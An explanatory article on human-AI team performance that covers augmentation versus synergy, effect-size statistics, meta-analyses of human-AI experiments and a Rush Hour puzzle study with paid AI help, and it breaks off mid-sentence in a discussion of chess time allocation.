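# Why human-AI teams often do no better than people working alone, even when the AI is precise

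## What it means for a human-AI team to succeed

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task, such as a radiologist with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, or a programmer with a coding assistant. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such teams, mostly to test whether people do better with the AI than without it. For example, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, 2026) gave people sliding-block puzzles and a helper program that always played a shortest route to the solution, at a price per move. The moves on the board were more precise with the helper, but players got no measurably further through the puzzles than people without it.

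Whether that is a failure depends on whose performance the team has to beat, and on which measure.

### Augmentation and synergy

Experiments can compare three conditions. *Human alone* is the person working without AI, *AI alone* is the system working without a person, and the *team* is the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, hold the team to two standards. It shows *augmentation* if it does better than the human alone, and *synergy* if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, put the same standards into symbols. Let P(H), P(A) and P(H+A) stand for the performance of the human, the AI and the team on one and the same measure. Then:

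- augmentation: P(H+A) > P(H)
- synergy: P(H+A) > max{P(H), P(A)}

The expression max{P(H), P(A)} is the larger of the two scores. Any team with synergy also has augmentation, but a team can perform better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to decide which of 30 Chicago hotel reviews came from real guests and which came from people who had never stayed there. The "AI" was a mock-up. The researchers fixed its answers so that it was right on 22 of the 30 reviews, or 73%, but told participants it was right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues report that humans alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%. The team did 14 points better than humans alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so there was augmentation without synergy. A participant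 who accepted every AI answer without reading the reviews would have scored 73%, higher than the average team.

A team's score can differ from the AI's only where the person departs from the AI's answer. The score rises each time the person corrects a mistake and falls each time they reject a right answer. In the hotel task, people rejected right answers more often than they corrected mistakes, which explains the 4-point loss. The opposite happened in a bird-identification task in the same study, with a mock AI of the same accuracy. Humans alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

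The 69% in the hotel example seems to belong to participants who saw both the AI's answers and notes on its weak spots, which warned them that it did badly on very short reviews and on reviews full of exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues put this group's gain between 6 and 22 points, and the middle of that range is the 14 points between 55% and 69%. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not score significantly higher than people working alone. The example's arithmetic is correct, but it is weaker evidence that AI advice without such notes augments people.

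Which standard to apply depends on the decision. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the final call, AI alone is not an option, so the useful standard is augmentation. An organisation that is free to choose should look for synergy, because without it the organisation could just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. An experiment can't test for synergy unless it also runs the AI by itself. Sometimes an AI-alone condition makes no sense. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of a chess player learning from an engine. If the outcome is how much the player has learned, the engine has no score to compare, and only augmentation can be tested.

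### Better steps and better results

Neither inequality specifies what P measures, and the choice can change whether a team counts as successful. *Local precision* is the quality of single moves, steps or judgements within a task. The *overall outcome* is the result people want from the task, such as a solved puzzle or a correct diagnosis, net of the time, effort and other resources used.

In the hotel experiment, AI help improved people's results on some reviews without a detectable improvement overall. The mock AI was right on 19 of 20 reviews, and on those 20, people who saw only its answers outscored people working alone by somewhere between 3 and 24 points. The AI was usually wrong on the other 10 reviews, and over all 30 the gain was not statistically significant. Cabrera and colleagues found the same pattern when people labelled satellite photographs. Performance improved on two thirds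 of the judgements but did not detectably change overall.

Working with an AI can take extra time, which counts against any gain in accuracy. In an invented example, a clerk working alone checks 100 invoices in 100 minutes and gets 90 right. With an AI checker, the clerk gets 95 right but takes 120 minutes, because reading its suggestions takes time.

| Measure | Clerk alone | Clerk with AI | Better |
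| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | With AI |
| Correct invoices per hour | 54 | 47.5 | Alone |
| Invoices checked by a deadline at 110 minutes | 100 | about 92 | Alone |
| Cost at £1 a minute and £10 an error, before any AI fee | £200 | £170 | With AI, if the fee is under £30 |

The clerk and the AI are the same in every row, but the verdict reverses after the first row and depends on a price in the last. Real experiments can also give different verdicts under different definitions of success. In the sliding-block study, precision rose, progress did not measurably change, and one of the two groups with AI help finished with less money left than the people without it. A headline that AI "improved performance", or that it did not, means little unless readers know which definition of success it uses.

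### Hedges' g, and what "no difference" means

Reviews that pool many experiments face a further problem, since one experiment reports percentages, another minutes and another marks out of ten. Vaccaro and colleagues convert them all to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical individual's score lies from the group's average.) The formula is

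g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

where the standard deviation pools the spread within the two groups and N is the number of people in both groups together. The last factor is there because small samples tend to exaggerate standardised differences. Suppose a team averages 69% and humans alone 55%, with 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 14 points. The raw ratio is 1, the correction is 0.984, and g comes out at 0.98. With only five people in each group the correction would be 0.90. By the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

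For measures where less is better, such as time or errors, the reviewers flip the sign so that a positive g always favours the team. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents rerun as new studies appear, can therefore report that teams beat humans alone by 0.53 on average but fell 0.35 short of the better of human and AI.

The common scale leaves out some information. If individual scores in the example were twice as spread out, the same 14 points would give a g of only about 0.5, though the gain in correct answers would be identical. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn in the 2026 paper that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make gains in them equivalent for someone making a practical decision. The invoice clerk's employer would therefore still have to choose a row.

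Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than one time in twenty. If a single experiment finds no significant difference between the team and the human alone, that does not show that the AI made no difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that the usual test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. Researchers can get a non-significant result because the AI is useless or because they tested a useful AI on too few people.

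In the hotel study, each group had about 25 people, and the estimated gain from AI answers plus notes had a margin of error of 8 points either way. The comparison between plain AI answers and no AI used groups of about the same size, so its margin should be similar. A true gain of 5 points, which many employers would pay for, could easily be "not significant" in that comparison.

Arguing that two conditions are practically equal requires a different test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard one. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points, and checks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of that size or larger. The researcher can call the conditions equivalent only if the data rule out both, and the hotel study was much too small for that. Unless an experiment includes such a test, "no better" means only that the experimenters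 could not detect an improvement.

### Two older ideas

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before anyone talked about human-AI teams. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways to make a forecast from facts about a person. A clinician can weigh the facts mentally, or someone can put them into an equation or a table. Grove and Meehl recall in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that about 20 studies existed at the time, and that the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one. By 1996 there were 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64.

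Clinicians usually had all the information that went into the formula, and often much more, but this did not make them more accurate than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for female students and more accurate for male students. Meehl also thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because it generally costs less, which is a judgement about overall outcome.

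Many practitioners answered that comparing clinical judgment with statistical formulas was pointless because they used both. Grove and Meehl reply that if an equation predicts a dental-school applicant will succeed and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. Saying that a team uses both methods therefore leaves open which prediction it follows when they disagree. Grove and Meehl's evidence compares people alone with AI alone (if a regression equation may stand in for AI), so it does not show how well a team would do when a clinician sees the formula's forecast before deciding.

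For what happens inside a team, the useful idea comes from research on groups of people. In 1972 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

In Steiner's account, a group's potential productivity is what its members' abilities would allow on a given task, and process loss is whatever part of that potential is lost in working together. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* calls this view pessimistic because in it a group can hardly ever reach its potential. Hackman and Morris later added a term for process gains (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012, *Group Performance and Leadership*).

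The potential depends on the kind of task. When people pull on a rope, it is the sum of what each can pull, and when climbers are roped together, the slowest sets the pace. When a group has to settle on one answer, the potential depends on the best answer any member brings. Judging hotel reviews is this last kind of task, so a human-AI team should score at least as high as its better member. The better member's score is the threshold for synergy, and the 4 points by which the team fell short in the hotel task are a process loss in Steiner's sense.

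A group may not use the right answer even when one of its members has it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment with US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the solution about one time in ten when the pilot had solved the problem before the discussion, but one time in three when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had solved it. Group members also try less hard when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when their own share seems to make little difference.

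A person working with an AI system can lose the gain at several points:

- in the price of help, and the time that goes on asking, waiting and checking;
- in the steps that the person still takes alone, which may decide the result however good the assisted steps are;
- in effort, if people work less hard once help is at hand;
- in error overlap, where human and AI are wrong on the same cases and neither can correct the other;
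- in the weighing of advice, when people reject good advice or follow bad;
- in communication, when a user leaves out something the assistant needs, or misreads its answer.

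## How often teams beat people alone, and how often they beat the AI

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from two meta-analyses by the same three researchers. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The first, which Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2024, mostly covers older AI that classifies or predicts. The second, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In both, teams on average did clearly better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

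On average, then, human-AI teams do better than people working alone, though in a substantial number of cases they don't. The two reviews give some idea of which cases these are.

### The 2024 review

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, and these contained 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI help or scored performance in several ways, so the reviewers had 370 effect sizes, each a Hedges' g for one comparison.

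Those 370 numbers aren't independent. If an experiment compares three AI interfaces with the same group of unaided people, and that group happens to perform poorly, all three interfaces look better than they are. The reviewers therefore used a three-level model that separates chance error, differences within an experiment and differences between experiments. They also widened their margins of error to allow for shared comparison groups.

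Teams beat humans alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages compatible with the data) from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. Compared with the better of human and AI, teams did worse by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). This loss stayed between 0.19 and 0.28 when the reviewers left out one paper at a time, so no single paper produced it.

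According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published file of referees' reports and authors' replies, the review's original 2023 manuscript covered 25 papers from a single year and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One referee found a single year too narrow. Another wanted the coding work cut because it didn't explain why or when teams succeed, and asked for an analysis of the features that go with success. The researchers dropped their experiments, roughly tripled the number of papers and added that analysis.

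### AutoAnalysis

The AI agents that run AutoAnalysis started from 1,759 records that the researchers had gathered from databases and earlier reviews. For every paper they accepted, the agents looked up the papers it cited and the papers that cited it. By 26 October 2026 this had produced 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read full papers, kept 420 and copied out the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

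| | 2024 review | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effect sizes | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effect sizes | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

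The last row is based on only 54 of the 451 experiments in AutoAnalysis, because the 2026 entry rule required a human-alone condition and a team condition but not an AI-alone condition. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with an AI-alone condition may differ systematically from the rest. If they do, the −0.35 figure might not hold for generative AI in general.

The second review found the same pattern with newer AI and an almost entirely different set of studies. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse, because the two intervals overlap over most of their length.

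### Which teams fail to beat people alone

Results varied widely around these averages. In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is chance. This percentage is called I². It doesn't measure how far apart the results are, but the 2024 review also gives the variance of the true effects. For teams compared with humans alone, the variance is 0.40, a standard deviation of about 0.63.

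If true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.63, roughly 16% of them are below zero, meaning the AI made people perform worse in those cases. About a quarter are below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect, and most experiments would be too small to detect those.

Synergy varies even more. Although its average is negative, the same calculation implies that about 42% of teams beat the better of human and AI. In decision tasks scored on accuracy, the team actually did better in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%.

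The best predictor of whether a team beats the human alone is which of the two is better at the task alone. One of the journal's referees had asked for results split this way, and the authors added them to the supplement:

| 2024 review | Effect sizes | Team against human alone | Team against the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone was stronger | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Human alone was stronger | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

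The two figures in the bottom row are equal because, when the human is stronger than the AI, a team that beats the human beats both.

The reviews disagree about that bottom row. In the 2024 data, people who were better than the AI still gained from it, by 0.39. Vaccaro and colleagues report in 2026 that teams with generative AI beat humans alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was. The later finding applies better to current tools, though it comes only from experiments that also measured the AI alone. It suggests that people who are better than a chatbot at a task may not gain from using one.

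Simple arithmetic makes the difference between the rows less surprising. Suppose a person gets 60% of cases right, an AI gets 80%, and the person copies the AI's answer on a random half of the cases. The team will score about 70%, which is 10 points better than the person alone, even though the person never judged which answers to copy. If the person gets 80% right and the AI gets 60%, copying at random lowers the person's score by 10 points. A person who is more accurate than the AI has to recognise which of its answers are worth taking to gain anything from it.

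The manuscript originally called any improvement over one partner "weak synergy". In the second round of review, a referee objected that if a stronger AI is just improving a weaker person's performance, the same is true of Google, Word and Photoshop, and "synergy" is the wrong word. In response, the authors renamed a gain over the human alone "human augmentation".

Giving people an AI that outperforms them doesn't guarantee that they'll do better than they would alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

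### Tasks, division of labour, explanations and participants

The 2024 review also compared decision tasks, where people choose among options or give a number, with creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a summary or an image. Compared with the better of human and AI, teams did worse by 0.27 on decisions and better by 0.19 on creation. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation is not, since it comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), makes a stronger claim than this result supports, that on many creative tasks teams are often better than the best of humans or AI working independently.

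The losses in decision tasks came from yes-or-no decisions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81). When people chose among several categories, the average was 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. So a finding that AI advice on decisions wastes the AI's ability might not apply, for example, to a doctor choosing among several possible diagnoses.

For generative AI, the performance gap between people and the AI may explain much of the difference between task types. In AutoAnalysis, the AI alone clearly outperformed humans alone on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally on creation tasks. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, a separate meta-analysis of 17 studies, also found only a small and non-significant advantage for generative AI. When people and the AI perform about equally, it matters less whether people copy the AI or overrule it.

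Division of labour means that the human and the AI handle different parts of a task. In 2024 the evidence on it consisted of four effect sizes from three experiments. These averaged 0.22 when teams were compared with the better of human and AI, versus −0.24 for all the other effect sizes, but the difference was not significant. AutoAnalysis has more such experiments, and in it division of labour was associated with better team results relative to both humans alone (p = 0.005) and the better of human and AI (p = 0.031). Here p is the probability of a difference at least that large if dividing the labour had no effect.

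The reviews also differ on whether it helps when the AI explains its answers. In the 2024 review, explanations made almost no difference. Teams beat humans alone by 0.62 with them and by 0.65 without. In AutoAnalysis, teams gained more over humans alone when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such advantage for synergy.

How well teams do may depend partly on whether people find out if the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Explanations were associated with a synergy of 0.30 when combined with feedback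 and −0.31 without it. Without feedback, people can judge only whether an explanation sounds convincing, because they can't learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. If Berger and colleagues are right, though, standard laboratory experiments understate what people could achieve with an AI they have used for months, at least in jobs where people soon learn the correct answer.

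The choice of participants may have a similar effect. Many experiments use crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In the 2024 review, they gained about as much from AI as other people did (0.62 against 0.66), but in AutoAnalysis they gained less (p < 0.001). Researchers tend to give crowdworkers different tasks, which could explain the smaller gain, so we can't infer from it that professionals doing their own work would gain more than average.

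### How far to trust the numbers

That last problem affects every comparison of this kind. Nobody assigned experiments at random to have explanations, crowdworkers or a division of labour, and these features overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues tested them one at a time in AutoAnalysis and didn't correct for the number of tests. Twenty tests on pure noise will produce, on average, one result below p = 0.05, and the synergy result for division of labour (p = 0.031) could easily be such a false positive. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and treat them as a source of hypotheses for new experiments.

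Both reviews probably overstate the gain over humans alone somewhat. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. A standard method estimated that no studies were missing from AutoAnalysis, but AutoAnalysis says that this doesn't settle the matter. Removing 49 outlying experiments reduced the gain from 0.53 to 0.45. Bias would have to be much stronger than that to reduce the average gain to zero.

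Publication bias is less likely to explain the average loss against the better of human and AI. Neither review found that small studies reported significantly different synergy results from large ones, and the 2024 review argues that publication bias should favour gains from teamwork, whereas it found a loss. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, since the AutoAnalysis figure shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when 8 outlying experiments are removed.

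AI agents chose the studies and extracted the numbers for AutoAnalysis, which is another possible source of error. OpenAI models did the main work, and an Anthropic model rechecked 30 random papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one paper in ten had contained an error, 30 random papers would still have included none of the errors about 4% of the time. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, and they note that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

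The most interesting challenge to the 2024 result comes from its own data. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people check AI answers, point out that the loss disappears if one looks only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. The yearly averages in the review's supplement are:

| Year of publication | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone | Team against the better of the two |
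| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0.64 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| 2021 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| 2022 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2023 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

After a referee asked about this trend, Vaccaro and colleagues added a discussion calling it a potential sign of progress and suggesting that researchers may have started designing experiments to bring out synergy. The middle columns suggest another explanation, that the AI in the later experiments may have been weaker compared with the people. Between 2020 and 2022, the team's lead over humans barely changed, but its result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Subtracting the columns puts the AI's lead over humans at roughly 0.85 in 2020 and −0.24 in 2022. This is crude, because each column is a separate average of standardised differences, but the change is large.

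If this is right, the loss disappeared because researchers tested people against weaker AI, and it should return when the AI is stronger again. In AutoAnalysis, the generative systems outperformed people on decisions, and the average loss on those decisions was 0.35. Better teamwork may also have contributed to the 2022 and 2023 results, but we can't separate the two explanations using the yearly averages.

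A referee objected in the first round that hospitals and courts keep people involved partly to catch rare, disastrous errors, which barely affect average performance. This objection applies to both reviews. In an invented example, an AI reading 1,000 scans makes 20 mistakes, of which 4 cost £100,000 each and the rest £1,000 each. A team reading the same scans makes 30 mistakes, but only one costs £100,000 and the rest cost £1,000 each. The team is less accurate than the AI (97% against 98%), but its mistakes cost £129,000 in total, compared with £416,000 for the AI's.

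In their reply to Nature Human Behaviour, the authors accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are. They could not recalculate the pooled results that way because many of the experiments had reported only overall accuracy.

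## A puzzle experiment in which AI help made moves more precise but not results better

A pooled average can show that a gain is missing, but not where in the task people lost it. To find that out, researchers have to record each step, as Luo and colleagues did in their sliding-block study by logging the moves, the pauses and the money spent. Their AI never played a bad move, so wrong advice can't explain why people with help did no better.

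### The game and its prices

The puzzle, Rush Hour, has cars two or three squares long on a six-by-six grid. Each car can slide only forwards or backwards, one square per move, and can't pass through another car. The player has to clear a path for a red car to leave the grid on the right.

Luo and colleagues recruited 66 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 22. The control group played without AI. People in the button group could press a button at any time and choose how many moves the AI should make for them. Before each puzzle, people in the timer group chose how many seconds of inactivity would trigger the AI and how many moves it would then make. Touching a car reset the timer. In both AI groups, the AI took over the board and moved the cars itself.

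The AI was a simple program that used breadth-first search. Starting from the player's current position, it checked every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reached a solved one. The first solution it found was therefore as short as possible.

After two practice puzzles, everyone solved two more without help so the researchers could measure each person's skill. They then played the five main puzzles: one beginner, two intermediate and two advanced. Puzzle 2, an intermediate one, takes at least 18 moves. The advanced puzzles, 4 and 5, take at least 49 and 55. The players didn't know these minimums.

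Each puzzle had a budget of $3 and ended when the money ran out. Every second cost 1 cent and every AI move cost 5 cents, so a player who never used the AI had 300 seconds. Participants received $4 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to the average amount they had left across the two unaided puzzles and the five main ones.

Five minutes is plenty of time for some Rush Hour puzzles but too little for others. In *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2011) collected solving times for 45 of these puzzles, mostly from university students. The median time was 15 seconds on the easiest puzzle, about 2 minutes on a typical one and 11 minutes on the hardest.

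### How the researchers measured success

Let O be the number of moves in the shortest solution, M the number of moves actually made by the person and the AI together, and B the money spent. Let R be the distance to the solution, in moves, at the closest point the player ever reached. Then:

- move precision = (O − R) / M
- maximum progress = 1 − R / O
- budget efficiency = (O − R) / B

O − R is the number of effective moves, or how many steps closer the player got to the solution. Suppose someone playing the 49-move puzzle makes 70 moves, gets within 14 moves of the solution and spends the full $3. The player has made 35 effective moves, so precision is 35/70 = 0.50, progress is 1 − 14/49 = 0.71 and efficiency is 11.7 effective moves per dollar. The researchers also recorded the money left when a player solved the puzzle, counting it as zero if the budget ran out.

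Precision measures single moves, while the other measures concern the overall outcome. Even without AI, people can solve a puzzle despite making many imprecise moves. Ragni, Steffenhagen and Fangmeier (2011), in *A Structural Complexity Measure for Predicting Human Planning Performance*, gave 20 people 21 Rush Hour tasks to solve alone. On one task of moderate difficulty, all 20 people found a solution but nobody found the shortest, and they used six moves too many on average. On two hard tasks, 18 and 16 people succeeded, with about 11 extra moves each. Rush Hour players can undo any move, so a wasted move only takes up time.

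### What happened

| Measure | Result | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move precision | Higher with the button than in the control group | 0.001 |
| Move precision | Higher with the timer than in the control group | below 0.001 |
| Maximum progress | No detectable difference among the three groups | 0.934 |
| Budget efficiency | No detectable difference among the three groups | 0.468 |
| Money left | More in the control group than with the timer | 0.049 |
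| Money left | More in the control group than with the button, but not significantly | 0.080 |

Luo and colleagues report the precision effect as odds ratios, where the odds are precision divided by one minus precision. The control group's odds were 0.483 times the button group's and 0.463 times the timer group's. For example, if the control group's precision was 0.50, the button group's would be about 0.67 and the timer group's about 0.68. For money left, the control group's odds were 1.56 times the timer group's. If people with the timer kept $1.50 of their $3, people in the control group would keep about $1.83.

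The evidence on money is weaker than the evidence on precision, because the p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold and the researchers tested several measures. Still, both comparisons with the control group suggest that the help cost more than it saved.

The two AI groups did not differ detectably from each other on any of these measures. However, people with the timer rated the AI as more helpful than people with the button did, once the researchers adjusted for how often each person had received help (p = 0.028). The timer group was also the one that finished with significantly less money than the control group.

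The AI help looks more effective when progress is compared second by second. On puzzle 2, the timer group was ahead of the control group for most of the first 110 seconds. On puzzle 4, the button group led between 120 and 190 seconds, and on puzzle 5 it led for most of the time between about 40 and 250 seconds, and occasionally after that. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that the AI sped people up on some puzzles.

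The budget helps explain why the leads didn't last. Someone who buys 24 AI moves spends $1.20 on them and has money left for at most 180 seconds of play, while someone working alone can play for the full 300. Buying help speeds up early progress but leaves less time to play. If the players had faced a deadline of two and a half minutes and no limit on spending, the button group would probably have done better than those working alone on both advanced puzzles.

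### Why precision was bound to rise

Every AI move follows a shortest route, so adding AI moves to a person's own moves raises precision even if the person plays exactly as before. Suppose a player makes 40 moves, of which 20 are effective. Precision is 20/40 = 0.50. The AI then adds 20 moves from the best position reached so far. Now 40 moves out of 60 are effective and precision is 0.67, with no improvement in the human. In general, if a person has made E effective moves out of M and the AI adds a moves, then

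(E + a) / (M + a) > E / M whenever E is less than M.

In this example the ratio of effective to wasted moves rises from 20:20 without AI to 40:20 with it. The odds of an effective move without AI are 0.5 times the odds with it, close to the 0.483 and 0.463 in the experiment. The AI's own moves could account for the entire rise in precision. The measure mixes both players' moves, so it can't show whether people's moves got better, got worse or stayed the same.

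AI moves don't always increase a player's maximum progress. If a player has wandered five moves away from their best position, the first five AI moves may only return them to it, though each move still counts fully against the player. This may be why one participant complained that the AI mostly repeated moves the participant had already made.

### What a move from the AI cost

Luo and colleagues don't give the full price of an AI move, but we can work it out from their rules. The AI takes half a second to select a car and half a second to move it, and it selects the car only once for consecutive moves. Each move therefore takes between half a second and a second, which adds 0.5 to 1 cent to the 5-cent fee, for a total of 5.5 to 6 cents.

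A person's own time costs 1 cent a second. Buying a move therefore saves money only if the person would need longer than about 5.5 to 6 seconds to make an effective move. That pace depends on speed as well as precision:

seconds per effective move = seconds per move / precision

A player might move cars almost at random, once every 1.5 seconds, and make two useless moves for every useful one. That player's precision is only a third, but each effective move costs 1.5 / (1/3) = 4.5 cents. The AI's precision is perfect, but its moves cost more. Nine of the 22 people in the control group said they had played by trial and error, which could be a sensible strategy at these prices.

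The same arithmetic shows how the AI would have done alone. The researchers did not run an AI-alone condition, but the program's behaviour is fixed, so we can calculate the result for the three puzzles whose lengths they report:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Cost if the AI makes every move | Slowest pace at which a person can finish alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 moves | $0.99 to $1.08 | 16.7 seconds per effective move |
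| 4 | 49 moves | $2.70 to $2.94 | 6.1 seconds per effective move |
| 5 | 55 moves | $3.03 to $3.30 | 5.5 seconds per effective move |

The AI would have finished the 49-move puzzle with 6 to 30 cents left, but it would have run out of money one to five moves before the end of the 55-move puzzle.

The last column matters because its values for the advanced puzzles are so close to the break-even pace. On puzzle 5, a player who needs the same time for every effective move doesn't need the AI if they are fast enough to finish alone. If they are slower, no mix of human and AI moves will fit within $3. On puzzle 4, someone who needs 10 seconds per effective move could finish only by handing at least 43 of the 49 moves to the AI.

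Real players progress unevenly through a puzzle. Jarušek and Pelánek observed that people explore rather randomly at first and move more directly near the solution. Li, Bnaya and Ma (2019), in *Predicting human decisions in a sequential planning puzzle with a large state space*, studied 86 Rush Hour players and found that errors, restarts and giving up were more likely far from the goal and just after an error. An AI move should therefore help most in those two situations.

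An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. A player faces the 49-move puzzle, in which 35 moves are easy for them and take 3 seconds each, and 14 are hard and take 20 seconds each.

| What the player does | Cost of own time | Cost of AI moves | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works alone | $3.85 | none | Runs out of money |
| Buys the 14 hard steps | $1.05 | $0.77 to $0.84 | Finishes with at least $1.11 left |
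| Buys 14 of the easy steps | $3.43 | $0.77 to $0.84 | Runs out of money |

In the last two rows, the AI makes the same number of moves, all of them perfect. In one row the player solves the puzzle with over a third of the budget left, and in the other the player would have been better off without help.

Participants seemed to ask for help when they were stuck. In the button group, the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the player's other pauses in the same puzzle. But once people used the AI, they used it a lot. The button group used it in 77 of 110 puzzles, and in those puzzles the AI made 24 moves on average. The fee for those moves was about $1.21, or roughly $1.33 to $1.45 including the cost of the running time. Using the AI would have saved money only if the player needed well over two minutes to make the same progress alone.

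The player in the earlier example made 40 moves, half of them effective, and bought another 20 from the AI. An equally skilled person without AI would need 80 moves to get equally far. If each of the 40 extra moves took just under 3 seconds, the time would cost about as much as the 20 AI moves. Both players would then reach the same position for about the same money, but the precision would be 0.67 with AI and 0.50 without it. The experiment produced this pattern, except that the control group had slightly more money left.

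### Did people buy help at the wrong times?

Luo and colleagues think people divided their budget badly between their own time and paid help. To divide it well, a player would have to keep comparing the cost of the next AI move with the time they would need to make an equally good move themselves. They would have to do so under time pressure, without knowing how long the puzzle was or how soon an idea would come. The researchers suggest that people followed a simpler rule and asked for help when progress stalled.

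They also suspect that people fell into a cycle in which visible progress made the AI seem useful, so they used it more without paying much attention to the downside. Participants who used more help did rate the AI as more helpful. However, they rated it only at the end, and the same correlation would appear if people who liked the AI from the beginning chose to use it more.

Some players may also have spent the money deliberately. Because the bonus was an average over seven puzzles, spending $1.21 on AI moves in one puzzle reduced a player's payment by only about 17 cents. Each second also cost one-seventh as much, so the break-even pace stayed the same. But paying 17 cents to avoid two minutes of hard thinking may have seemed like a good deal, even if it lowered the player's score.

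To test the allocation explanation directly, the researchers would have needed to know what another second of thinking was worth to each player at each point. There is a study that estimates this for chess. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used data from Lichess, a website where people play chess with a fixed amount of time for all their moves. Thinking longer tends to produce a better move but leaves less time for later ones. If players divide their time optimally, then

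gain in the chance of winning from one more second on this move = loss in the chance of winning from having one second less afterwards.

If the left side is smaller, the player is thinking for too long.

Howard had about 68 million moves from April 2017 and evaluations of the positions by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. He estimated the right side of the equation by comparing how often people won from similar positions with different amounts of time on the clock. The left side is harder to estimate because people think longest about the most difficult moves, which makes thinking look less useful than it is. Howard therefore matched moves by the same player, at the same turn and in about equally good positions, from games with different time limits. A player thinks longer in a five-minute game than in a three-minute game for reasons that have little to do with how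 hard the move is.

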